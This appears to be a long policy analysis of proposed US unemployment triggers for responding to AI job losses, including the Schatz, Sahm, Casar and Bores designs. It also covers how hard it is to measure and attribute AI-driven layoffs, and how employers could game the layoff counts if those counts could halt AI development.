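Schatz was planning two bills on AI and work, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. One, which has no trigger, would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining. The other would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. Grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers would then have to put employment effects first in their decisions.

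The main advantage of an automatic rule is speed. AI could change the workforce faster than Congress can agree on a response, and if a rule is already law, Congress doesn't have to reach agreement during a crisis. But the action the rule triggers is mild. An agency might fund a road project that employs more people over one that employs fewer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency had given employment enough priority.

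The plan also does not specify when the response would end, or whether "two quarters" refers to quarterly averages or to every month in those quarters. In early 2026, Schatz's office described it as a bill for the coming months. It is not among the six bills on AI and jobs that GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists for the year to 15 March 2026, nor is it in a September Fortune round-up of such legislation.

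### The rule tested on past recessions

The table applies a 5.5% rule to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly unemployment figures since 1990, using the current, revised data. The response would start when the average rate, rounded to one decimal place, had been above 5.5% for two quarters in a row. It would end after the first quarter at 5.5% or below, which is an assumption because Schatz has not specified an ending. The start and end dates are the months in which the deciding figures came out. The recession dates are from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates US recessions. The last column is for a different rule, which the next part explains.

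| Recession | 5.5% rule switches on | 5.5% rule switches off | Sahm rule switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 to March 1991 | January 1991 | April 1995 | November 1990 |
| None | October 1995 | April 1996 | – |
| March to November 2001 | July 2002 | October 2004 | July 2001 |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | January 2009 | April 2015 | March 2008 |
| February to April 2020 | October 2020 | October 2021 | May 2020 |

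Since 1990, the rule would have switched on five times, never because of AI, and stayed on for a little over 14 years in total, or almost two-fifths of the time.

The rule would also have been slow. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, but the rule would not have triggered a response until October, when the rate was already below 8%. The response to the 2001 recession would have come even later, about eight months after the recession ended, because unemployment averaged exactly 5.5% in the last quarter of 2001 and the rule requires it to exceed 5.5%.

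Using one level for both starting and stopping means that a brief dip in unemployment can interrupt the response. In 1995, the response would have ended in April because a single quarter averaged 5.5%, then started again in October. An ending threshold of 5.0% would have prevented this interruption but kept the response going until July 1997. The averages for the first quarters of 1996 and 2015 were both about 5.53%, so without rounding the response would have lasted three months longer each time.

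Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It would have to rise by more than 1.5 points to meet Schatz's condition, which is roughly 2.6 million more people out of work in a labour force of about 170 million. The same report described stalled hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job well before unemployment nears 5.5%.

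### The Sahm rule

A trigger can instead depend on how far unemployment has risen. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed the best-known rule of this kind in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. If *u*ₜ is the unemployment rate in month *t*, its three-month average is

*a*ₜ = (*u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₂) ÷ 3

and the rule fires when

*a*ₜ − (the lowest of *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁₂) ≥ 0.5

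In the three months to February 2008, for example, unemployment was 5.0%, 5.0% and 4.9%, an average of 4.97%. The lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months was 4.43%, in spring 2007. The difference was 0.53 points, so the rule triggered when the February figures came out in March 2008, ten months before the 5.5% rule would have. It also triggered earlier in each of the other three recessions, by two months to a year.

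The gap would probably be wider now, because unemployment is starting from a low level. If the rate held at 4.0% through November 2026 and then rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, the Sahm rule would trigger in June 2027, on figures showing 4.6% unemployment. Schatz's rule would trigger in October 2028, on figures showing 6.2%.

Because the Sahm rule reacts quickly, it can give false alarms. It was triggered in August 2024, when the three-month average unemployment rate had risen by about half a point from a very low level, but no recession followed. The rule can also miss a slow rise. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, it would go from 4.0% to 8.8% in ten years, but the three-month average would never be more than 0.48 points above its low of the previous year. Schatz's rule would catch that rise within four years. Missing slow rises is a serious weakness if AI replaces workers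 gradually, as employers get used to it.

The rule is also poorly suited to ending a response. Once unemployment has stayed at a higher level for about a year, the lowest rate of the previous twelve months equals the current rate, so the difference falls to zero even though unemployment has not fallen. A sensible design might start the response when either rule is met and end it only when unemployment falls below a fixed level.

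Some legislators already want to use a formula like Sahm's to decide when to extend unemployment benefits. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) would extend them when the three-month average of national unemployment is at least 0.5 percentage points above an earlier low, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, expanded on that bill in October 2026 because of fears about AI. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a draft that would raise minimum benefits, cover more kinds of workers and pay benefits for longer in downturns.

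Unemployment benefits under Wyden's draft bill could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The national rate has been that high in only two periods since 1990, from March 2009 to the end of 2011 and for four months in 2020. The draft would also pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 extra weeks while they retrain. Those retraining payments would require someone to decide which workers technology had displaced, whereas the 52-week benefits would depend only on the unemployment rate.

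The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) has a separate section on what happens to workers' remaining benefits when their state's extended period ends. A bill to pause AI development would need a similar section for work already under way. Blake thought the draft was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee, but Democrats will control the Senate from January.

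### Casar's tax on AI companies

Casar's bill has advanced further than Schatz's plan. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was introduced on 6 August and referred to two committees. PRIA's summary for households, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists three other Democrats as cosponsors and records no votes.

The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large AI models. A company would owe the larger of two amounts. At the lowest rates, these would be 2% of the market value of the tokens its models processed and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. At those rates, a company with tokens worth $10 billion and revenue of $8 billion would pay $240 million, based on its revenue, because the tax on its tokens would be only $200 million. Casar said the double calculation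 would stop companies from lowering their tax by changing what counts as a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

Both percentages rise when the U-4 unemployment rate goes above 5.0%. U-4 adds discouraged workers to the official rate. These are people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have stopped because they think there is no work for them:

U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labour force + discouraged workers) × 100

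With a labour force of 170 million, unemployment of 4.0% and half a million discouraged workers, U-4 would be 7.3 million ÷ 170.5 million, or about 4.3%, so the tax would apply at its lowest rates. U-4 seems a slightly better indicator than the official rate for this purpose. A translator who lost her work to AI and gave up looking would drop out of the official rate after four weeks but could stay in U-4 for up to a year.

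The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the agency that employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as childcare, house building and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. Casar (quoted by TaxProf Blog) argued that training alone would be inadequate during mass unemployment.

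A tax that changes gradually avoids some of the problems of a single threshold. A small error in U-4 should change Casar's tax only slightly, while under Schatz's rule the difference between 5.5% and 5.6% can decide whether the government acts. Casar's bill also needs no separate release condition, because the tax falls as unemployment falls. The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A pause is harder to design this way, since a training run either continues or stops. Pacing could be adjusted gradually, and a government might, for instance, lengthen Amodei's waiting period by some number of days for each point of unemployment, though none of these bills includes this.

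Casar told the New York Times that the tax "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss". But U-4 rises with job losses from any cause, so layoffs in a banking crisis would also raise AI companies' taxes. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work, but the Bureau's findings would not affect the tax rate.

Casar's proposal is the most likely of the three to slow AI down, though it would do so by discouraging use. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug", because delayed layoffs would give workers more time to adapt. He also wants to offset the tax advantage of automation, since employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI.

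At the starting rates, the tax would have little effect on any one layoff. If an employer replaced a worker earning $60,000 a year with AI services costing $10,000, it would pay an extra $300 even if the AI company passed on the whole 3% tax. The employer would save $4,590 in payroll tax alone, and more than $54,000 altogether. The tax would have to be many times higher to change that decision, and it would not directly stop the AI company from training a better model.

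Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are also doubtful about AI taxes in general. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that they accept such a tax would slow adoption, but warn that it would "likely do far less than its supporters hope". They would rather reform the taxation of capital as a whole. That might well raise more money, but Casar's tax would bring in revenue as soon as people used AI, even if employers dismissed workers before the AI companies made a profit.

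The industry may not fight hard over the starting rates. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Amodei himself has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. Companies have more reason to worry about how high the tax could go if unemployment rose sharply.

### Bores's AI dividend

Bores published his plan in April 2026 as a campaign proposal, not a bill, while running for the House of Representatives in New York. According to a policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the government would start paying Americans directly once AI "meaningfully displaces" workers. A tax on AI use, government shares in the leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would fund the plan. Some of the money would go to training and government oversight of AI.

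Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. An insurer needs to know what counts as a fire, and he lists three signals in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*. Any one of them would be enough:

- a sustained decline in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one;
- falling or flattened pay in the sectors affected by AI;
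- a rapid rise in productivity due to AI without a matching rise in jobs.

Bores wants these triggers to leave no room for political discretion, but that would require numerical definitions of "sustained" and "rapid". Without them, officials would have to decide what the words mean, probably under pressure to start or withhold the payments.

The signals could detect harm that the Schatz and Casar bills would miss. Someone who stops looking for work eventually drops out of both the official unemployment rate and U-4, but still lowers labour force participation. A worker who keeps her job at half the pay isn't counted as unemployed, but the second signal might capture her case.

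But participation also falls for reasons unrelated to AI. It fell from about 67% in 2000 to below 63% in 2015, partly because a large generation was reaching retirement age. A simple rule triggered by sustained decline could have paid an AI dividend for much of that time. Adjusting for age would help. The third signal is hard to use because someone would have to work out how much of the rise in productivity was due to AI.

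Letting any one of three signals start the payments also makes false alarms more likely. If each signal had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Requiring all three signals at once would cut the chance to 0.1%, but people could then wait years for payments while one signal lagged behind the others. Accepting more false alarms is probably the right choice for a programme that hands out money.

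### What a false alarm costs

None of these proposals would halt AI training at a stated unemployment rate, and neither would the company policies, the draft treaties, the Sanders bills or the six bills in GovAI's list, which mainly collect data and support worker training. Casar and Bores also have a practical reason not to combine their plans with a halt to AI use, since taxing that use would fund part of those plans.

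A false alarm matters much less when a trigger pays extra benefits than when it pauses AI development. If a banking crisis raises unemployment, a rule meant for job losses caused by AI will still send money to people who have lost their jobs and need it. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

Unlike benefits, a halt to AI development helps workers only if AI is causing the unemployment. A rise in unemployment can therefore justify paying benefits without justifying a halt. A ban on AI training tied to Schatz's rule would have run from January 2009 to April 2015 because of a housing and banking crisis. It would not have restored any jobs, and it would have been in force in 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition.

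The downsides also differ in size. Paying a million people $400 a week for 13 extra weeks would cost $5.2 billion, but the recipients would spend much of it, and a government can stop the payments when unemployment falls. A halt to AI would delay useful products, and companies might lose researchers they could not easily rehire. If the halt covered data centres, it would also put construction workers out of work during a recession, which could raise unemployment further and keep the trigger on. Longer benefits might have a similar effect by making people less eager to find work, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a study of California from 2000 to 2020 that found little sign of this.

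The earlier formula for choosing a threshold, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed one, makes the difference clearer. If needless benefits do a tenth as much harm as withholding needed ones, the government should act once the probability of real harm passes about 9%. If a needless halt does four times as much harm as failing to stop AI from taking jobs, the government should wait until it is 80% sure. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who wants a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of AI takeover, would put *F* much lower.

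Legislators seem to have made the opposite mistake with unemployment benefits, setting triggers that fire too rarely. Since 1970, a federal programme has offered 13 to 20 extra weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, blames badly designed triggers for the programme's very limited role in recessions. Congress has had to step in nine times with temporary extensions. The standard trigger requires a state's insured unemployment rate, which counts only people claiming benefits, to be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average over the same weeks of the previous two years. When unemployment stays high for two years, the second requirement can end the extra benefits while people still need them.

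The first requirement also has a problem. Equitable Growth cites official 2022 figures showing that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits did not apply. A trigger based on benefit claims will not count these people, so Schatz and Casar are right to use survey figures.

A higher threshold would make an unemployment trigger less likely to halt AI development because of an ordinary recession. If Schatz's rule had required unemployment above 10% for two quarters, it would not have fired at any time since 1990. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, but the quarterly average did not exceed 10% in that quarter or the next, and it did so in only one quarter of 2020. However, if unemployment started at 4.0%, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work before such a rule fired. By then, employers would have had at least six months to replace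 workers with models already on sale, and a halt to training would leave those models in use.

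## Measuring how many jobs AI has cost

An unemployment trigger with a lower threshold would take effect sooner, but somebody would have to separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost to an ordinary recession. That requires measuring how many people are out of work and how many of them would have had jobs without AI. Official US statistics measure the first fairly well, though less well than they used to, but nobody yet has a reliable method for measuring the second.

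### The household survey

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households each month and asks what each person aged 16 or over did in one week, usually the one containing the 12th. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more, so about three-quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts the results for seasonal patterns, such as the rush of young people into the labour market each June, and publishes the rate about three weeks after the survey week.

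Because the survey covers only a sample, the unemployment rate can move by chance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, a one-month change has to reach about 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90% level. If true unemployment stayed the same, the survey would still show a change at least that large about one month in ten. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were statistically significant. The fall from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026 was too small, and a trigger that depended on a one-month change of 0.1 points would often respond to noise.

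The survey has also become less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) told Congress in April that the response rate, in percent, had fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago. A net change of fewer than 50 answers can therefore move the headline unemployment rate by a tenth of a point, or roughly 170,000 people. The Bureau now needs two months of data, rather than one, to confirm a change of 0.18 points. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, is somewhat reassuring. It reports that the agencies' own studies found the lower response rates had only limited effects on the survey's accuracy.

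The Bureau wants to let people answer online, but they may answer differently on a screen than they would to an interviewer. It proposes running a second survey alongside the official one for about 18 months, so that it can distinguish the effects of changing the questionnaire from changes in the economy. Legislators should probably wait until that test is finished before writing a trigger.

Sometimes there is no figure, as when the survey stopped during the federal shutdown of October and November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that September's figures came out more than six weeks late, that nobody collected October's, and that the Bureau could not produce an estimate for the fourth quarter. A rule that counts quarters, like Schatz's, would have had no figure to use. Unless the law named a substitute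 in advance, officials would have to choose one during a dispute about whether to halt an industry.

Revisions are a bigger problem for the count of jobs on company payrolls than for the unemployment rate, which the Bureau changes only slightly when it updates its seasonal adjustments each year. According to GAO, the estimate of job growth for July 2023 was first 187,000, then 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally, a year and a half later, 148,000. A trigger based on payrolls could start a pause that the corrected figures would not have justified.

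Labour force estimates can also mislead because the Census Bureau updates its population estimates every January, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does not revise earlier official figures to match. The 2026 update lowered the estimated labour force by 1.4 million people and the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points, according to the BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. As a result, the labour force appeared to shrink by a million in the year to November 2026, but it grew by 337,000 in the experimental series, which removes the break (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Bores's plan to pay a dividend after a sustained decline in participation could therefore start payments because of a population update.

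### People the unemployment rate leaves out

In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs and the unemployment rate fell. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month. This is arithmetically possible. If unemployment was 4.1% in a labour force of 170 million, and 178,000 unemployed people stopped looking for work, the rate would fall to 4.0% without anyone finding a job. Berger thinks that the job market was slowly improving and that the mismatch between the jobs and unemployment figures was mostly monthly noise. Either explanation could be right, and the unemployment rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

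The Bureau publishes broader measures that include some of the people the official rate leaves out. U-4, the indicator in Casar's tax bill, adds discouraged workers. U-5 adds everyone else who wants a job, could take one, and has looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. U-6 adds people who work part-time because they cannot get full-time work. Including part-time workers matters for AI because an employer may cut hours before cutting staff, and the official rate treats anyone who did one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed.

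U-6 is much higher than the official unemployment rate, so it would need its own threshold. It stood at 8.2% in December 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force*. That figure is not seasonally adjusted, and it had jumped from 7.7% to 8.4% between September and November, so a law would also have to specify whether to use seasonally adjusted figures. There was little sign of shrinking hours in November 2026. The number of part-time workers who wanted full-time jobs fell by 8% in a month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026).

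None of these measures includes lower pay, although Bores's second signal might cover it. In the year to November 2026, hourly wages rose by 3% and prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought less, while the unemployment rate fell.

Graduates who don't get hired are harder to classify. A graduate who is applying for jobs counts as unemployed even if she has never had one. If she starts a master's degree instead, or puts off her search, she counts as outside the labour force, and if she waits tables, she counts as employed. One remedy is to track the share of young people with jobs, which falls whether or not those without jobs are searching. But it also falls when more young people go to college, and it counts a graduate waiting tables the same as one working as a programmer.

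Survey estimates for small groups are also noisy. If each respondent represents 3,500 people, a group of 3.5 million young graduates would have about 1,000 respondents. With 6% of them unemployed, the rate would have to change by about 1.7 points from one June to the next to be statistically significant, even if the respondents were treated as a simple random sample. AI could therefore raise the group's unemployment rate by a quarter in a year, from 6% to 7.5%, and the rise might not be statistically significant in a single month's survey.

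### What employers say about layoffs

The most direct way to attribute a job loss to AI is to ask the employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI. The count covers only announced cuts, so it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

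Employers' explanations for job cuts also change quickly. In May 2026, employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts, about 40% of that month's total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. By October the figure was 1,265. The drop was too fast to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers. A few large employers may have made their cuts in the spring, or employers may have become less inclined to blame AI. A trigger set at 30,000 AI-attributed cuts a month would have been met in May but would have seemed unnecessary by autumn.

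Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are weak. By contrast, only 1% of laid-off workers in a June Gallup poll named AI as the main reason, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Gallup noted that this may understate AI's indirect effect, since employers can use AI to reorganise a department without attributing the layoffs to it. Workers may also not know that AI played a part.

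The count also depends on what qualifies as a job lost to AI. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, has suggested that whether or not AI is replacing particular jobs, the money that used to pay for them is going to AI. If a company lays off 500 people to afford more chips, and no AI system does their work, a worker might reasonably count those jobs as lost to AI. But a rule meant to detect that machines can now do people's jobs should exclude those layoffs.

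A rule would also have to specify whether new jobs offset lost ones. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. On a net count, AI has so far added more jobs than employers say it has removed. But the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few will go to graphic designers who were laid off, so the gross count of lost jobs seems the better measure of harm.

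### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

Economists can compare occupations instead of relying on anyone's stated reasons. If AI is reducing employment, jobs it can do should grow more slowly than jobs it can't, while a general slump should hurt both. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) at Stanford University, is the best-known study of this kind. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

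By September 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations more exposed to AI, relative to the less exposed ones. The researchers controlled for company-wide changes, since a firm in trouble may stop hiring programmers and receptionists alike. Employment of more experienced workers in the more exposed occupations held steady.

The study has since changed its main measure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, now lead with a simpler calculation that has no statistical controls. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

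1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened, but the 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable. With controls, the July 2025 gap was 13%. A trigger set at 14% would therefore have been met under one method but not the other, using the same payroll records. Any law built on such a study would have to fix the method in advance and keep using it even after researchers found a better one.

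The 19% gap also doesn't measure unemployment, because it can widen when young people take jobs in other occupations. If two groups of occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but ten take jobs in the other group instead of the exposed one, the groups employ 90 and 110. The gap is then 18%, although everybody is working. Such shifts may explain part of the result, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. Young people still fared poorly, since employment grew in every older group, and a would-be programmer who takes a warehouse job instead has lost out. But the researchers found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

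Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some evidence does suggest AI played a role. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when they exclude technology firms, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample also includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and has a larger share of AI-exposed jobs than the country as a whole. They acknowledge that estimates with company-level controls have become more sensitive to the exact method.

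Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the official household survey. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is always higher when a new class arrives. The rate did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, which raised the rate by nearly two points, and still found no significant increase in 2026.

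The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because one measures employment in particular occupations and the other measures unemployment across all of them. Graduates who can't get into software may be finding other work. Fairlie and Wu's comparison years also include 2023 to 2025, so an effect that built up gradually would already be in their baseline, and the survey is too small to rule out a modest rise. Still, if AI had seriously damaged graduates' chances of finding any job, some sign of it should have appeared by August. Fairlie and Wu cite four recent studies that find sizeable declines linked to AI and four that find little effect or favour another explanation. That split seems to represent the field fairly, and a government could not base an automatic halt on evidence this divided.

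### 208,000 layoffs in a labour force of 170 million

Suppose every one of Goldman's 208,000 layoffs was really due to AI, and that nobody who lost a job found another. The effect on the unemployment rate would be

208,000 ÷ 170,000,000 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

That total covers three and a half years of layoffs, but it is little more than half the smallest monthly change the household survey can detect. It would amount to about 59 respondents in the survey. The true effect on unemployment is smaller, because most of the people dismissed in 2023 will have found work or left the labour force.

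The count leaves out hiring that never happened, which may be the larger part of the loss. Using its own model, Goldman estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, or 0.08 points a year. The Stanford gap can be used to make a more pessimistic guess. If five million people (an invented figure) aged 22 to 25 would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 950,000 jobs. If none of those people had found other work, unemployment would be nearly 0.6 points higher. Even an increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a mild slowdown.

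The forecasts are for much larger losses. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first of those years has passed with the rate still near 4%. Reaching 10% would take about 49 times as many job losses as Goldman has counted, and reaching 20% about 131 times as many. To get from 4.0% in November 2026 to 10% by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by about 0.14 percentage points, or 243,000 people, every month. The household survey's errors make the losses so far hard to detect, but it would normally pick up a rise that fast within two or three months.

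Other forecasters expect job losses to come more slowly or later. Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026), but it doesn't expect the losses to come at a steady rate, because companies have tended to wait for downturns to make automation layoffs. The bank predicts another year of little hiring and little firing (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026).

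If Goldman is right about downturns, job losses will be hardest to attribute to AI when attribution matters most. Suppose unemployment rises by three points in a recession, and employers use the recession to replace a million people with AI. Those job losses would account for about 0.6 points of the rise. A rule that excludes recessions would miss them, while a rule that includes recessions would wrongly attribute the other 2.4 points to AI. Comparing occupations would help, but recessions also hit some occupations harder than others, and they hit young workers hardest.

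### Making companies report

Two bills would require explanations that are now voluntary. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies, some large private ones and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill, and how many workers they were retraining. Congress had not passed the bill by the summer of 2026, and it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

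New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. She had taken no public position by late July, according to the National Law Review. The act would apply to businesses operating in New York with more than 50 employees and to publicly traded ones of any size. By 1 March each year, they would have to estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of it, whose hours had gone up or down, and how many positions they had left unfilled. They would also have to describe the tasks AI was doing and how people supervised it. If Hochul signs, the first reports will be due in March 2027.

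| | Warner–Hawley bill | New York act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Public companies, some private ones, federal agencies | Businesses with over 50 employees, and all public companies |
| How often | Every quarter | Every year, by 1 March |
| Includes posts left unfilled | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Not passed by Congress | Passed by the legislature, sent to the governor |

Both would fill the biggest gap in Goldman's count, because layoff announcements omit posts that a company decides not to fill. But a company may not know the answer. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that outside clear cases, such as a chatbot replacing customer service staff, most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replacing them directly. If ten lawyers with AI do the work of twelve, and the firm gains clients and later loses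 some, it cannot tell from its records how many posts AI removed.

The software company Oracle disclosed in June 2026 that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, and separately that its use of AI had led to reductions, but it did not say how many of the 21,000 were due to AI. New York's wording makes this problem worse because it covers jobs affected "in whole or in part". One company might report every layoff in which AI played some role and another only those in which it was decisive, so the combined total would mean very little. GovAI raised the same doubt about the federal bills, questioning whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

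The reports would still be useful. If a company uses the same definition every year, its reports will at least show whether its own figure is rising, and the descriptions of tasks could help economists improve their lists of exposed occupations.

### When the number could halt an industry

Employers currently risk little by blaming AI for a layoff or by not mentioning it. If the total number of layoffs attributed to AI could stop AI development, some employers would have much at stake in what they reported. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem usually called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

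AI developers would have the strongest reason to underreport job losses, followed by customers who depend on their next model. Without lying, a company could describe a cut as a restructuring, let people leave without replacing them, move the work to contractors who aren't on its payroll, or tell its managers not to record why a vacancy was closed. New York's maximum penalty for failing to report is $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, a negligible amount for a large company. Auditors could confirm that 500 people had left but would struggle to prove why.

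Some companies would want the count of jobs lost to AI to be high. An AI developer that had fallen behind might welcome a pause, as Alaga and Schuett feared about safety tests, and so might a firm whose business AI was undercutting. Many more companies would exaggerate for the reasons they already do. With thousands of companies reporting, few could change a national total much on their own, and most would probably still be more concerned with their investors and staff. The largest employers could change it, however. If Oracle had attributed all 21,000 of its lost jobs to AI in one month, those cuts would have equalled more than half of Challenger's record.

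Employers could also change when they lay people off, as well as what they report. As the total approached a threshold that would stop companies from deploying AI, those planning to replace staff might rush to do it first, which would set off the trigger. Others might delay layoffs until the risk of a pause had passed. New York's legislators faced a mild form of this problem. An earlier version of their bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, giving every employer a reason to report that it had replaced no one. The sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because nobody had a clear enough plan for the money, but removing it probably also made honest answers more likely.

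Comparisons between occupations are harder to manipulate, but employers could still distort them by renaming their junior programmers, because ADP's system sorts workers partly by job title. The Stanford researchers also rely on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude to tell automation from assistance. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, wants New York to get more of its information from AI laboratories, which would be faster than annual reports. That seems sensible for research, but if the data were used for a trigger, the companies facing a halt would supply part of the evidence for it.

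Employers have almost no way to manipulate the household survey, because the Census Bureau chooses the households. The risk of manipulation comes from governments. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report and, without giving evidence, accused her of rigging the figures. No one has shown that the unemployment rate has been manipulated since. But if a rise in the rate could trigger a pause in AI development and stop the country's largest investment boom, whoever runs the bureau would face more pressure than ever before.

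### Indicators that could support a trigger

| Indicator | Delay before a figure appears | Evidence that AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, U-4 or U-6 | About three weeks after the survey week | None |
| Job cuts announced and blamed on AI | Days after the month ends | The employer's word |
| Gap between exposed and less exposed occupations | About six weeks for the latest Stanford paper | Suggestive |
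| Warner–Hawley reports | Up to three months before the quarter closes, plus filing time | The employer's estimate |
| New York reports | 2 to 14 months | The employer's estimate |

Announced job cuts are published soonest, but they are the least suitable trigger because employers control them and the totals can change thirtyfold in five months. New York's reports would arrive too late to trigger a pause, since a job lost in January 2027 would not have to appear in one until March 2028.

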